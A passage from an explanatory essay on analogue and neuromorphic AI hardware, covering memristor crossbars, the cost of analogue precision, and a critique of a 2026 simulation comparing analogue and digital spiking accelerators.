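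Clocked chips have kept improving. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, performs about 1.6 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, while a Rubin GPU performs about 7 × 10¹², even including the energy for its share of the cooling. Some of that gain comes from better circuits, which Cannell's threefold estimate for transistors didn't cover.

His advice to keep the weights beside the arithmetic still holds despite most of these objections, since real chips do use 10 fJ or more per millimetre to move data. But he doesn't advise using spikes, and "neuromorphic" as he uses the word doesn't require them. The closest he comes to arguing for spikes is in a footnote, where he notes that a spike carries more information when spikes are rare.

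### Analogue circuits with and without spikes

The analogue circuit that Cannell considers best for this job is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a small device at each crossing. The device can be a memristor, a resistor that a chip can set to different values and that keeps its value without power. Each horizontal wire carries an input voltage V, and each memristor lets through a current equal to V times its conductance G (how easily it carries current). The currents add up on the vertical wire:

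I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This is the weighted sum from an ordinary neural network, with conductances as the weights. The chip doesn't read any weights from memory, and the addition happens by itself. The inputs can be spikes, which are fixed pulses, or ordinary numbers, represented by voltages of different sizes.

The main weakness of analogue arithmetic is precision. Each extra bit needs about four times as many charged particles, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes about 256 times as many. A digital multiplier needs only about four times as much circuitry for the same step. Analogue arithmetic therefore makes most sense for networks that tolerate low precision.

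A simulation by Qu, Utailawon and colleagues (2026), in *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task*, gives an idea of the possible savings. They trained a small spiking network to steer a predator towards moving prey. The network has four inputs, each represented by up to 25 spikes, 30 hidden units and one output. They then designed two versions of the hardware, one with memristors and analogue neurons and one with digital circuits. The analogue version used 12.7 times less energy per spike and was 1.26 times faster, and its steering closely matched the original software's.

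Both the analogue and digital versions use spikes, so the 12.7-fold saving comes from replacing digital circuits with analogue ones and isn't evidence for spikes. The figure is also rough. Qu and colleagues simulated the analogue circuit on a 45-nanometre process and estimated the digital one from the expected properties of a 5-nanometre process, which should favour the digital side. On the other hand, they gave the digital version 16-bit weights, although the memristors have only 100 levels, which fit in 7 bits. The network also has only 150 connections, so it avoids most of the problems of a large one, such as long wires and thousands of slightly different devices.

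Spikes could still make analogue chips cheaper to run. A crossbar that works with ordinary numbers needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and output currents into digital numbers. These converters often use more energy than the crossbar. A spiking crossbar needs only on-off inputs and a comparator, a circuit that detects when V crosses the threshold. An analogue chip also saves most of the energy that a digital chip uses to update V.

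In Qu and colleagues' design, however, the comparators use 62% of the energy, the circuits that add up the current use 36%, and everything else, including the memristors, uses about 2%. The comparators have to monitor V throughout a window of up to 25 spikes. A converter that halves the remaining range at each step can distinguish the same 26 levels with five comparisons. An analogue chip without spikes might therefore use even less energy, but Qu and colleagues didn't design one for comparison.
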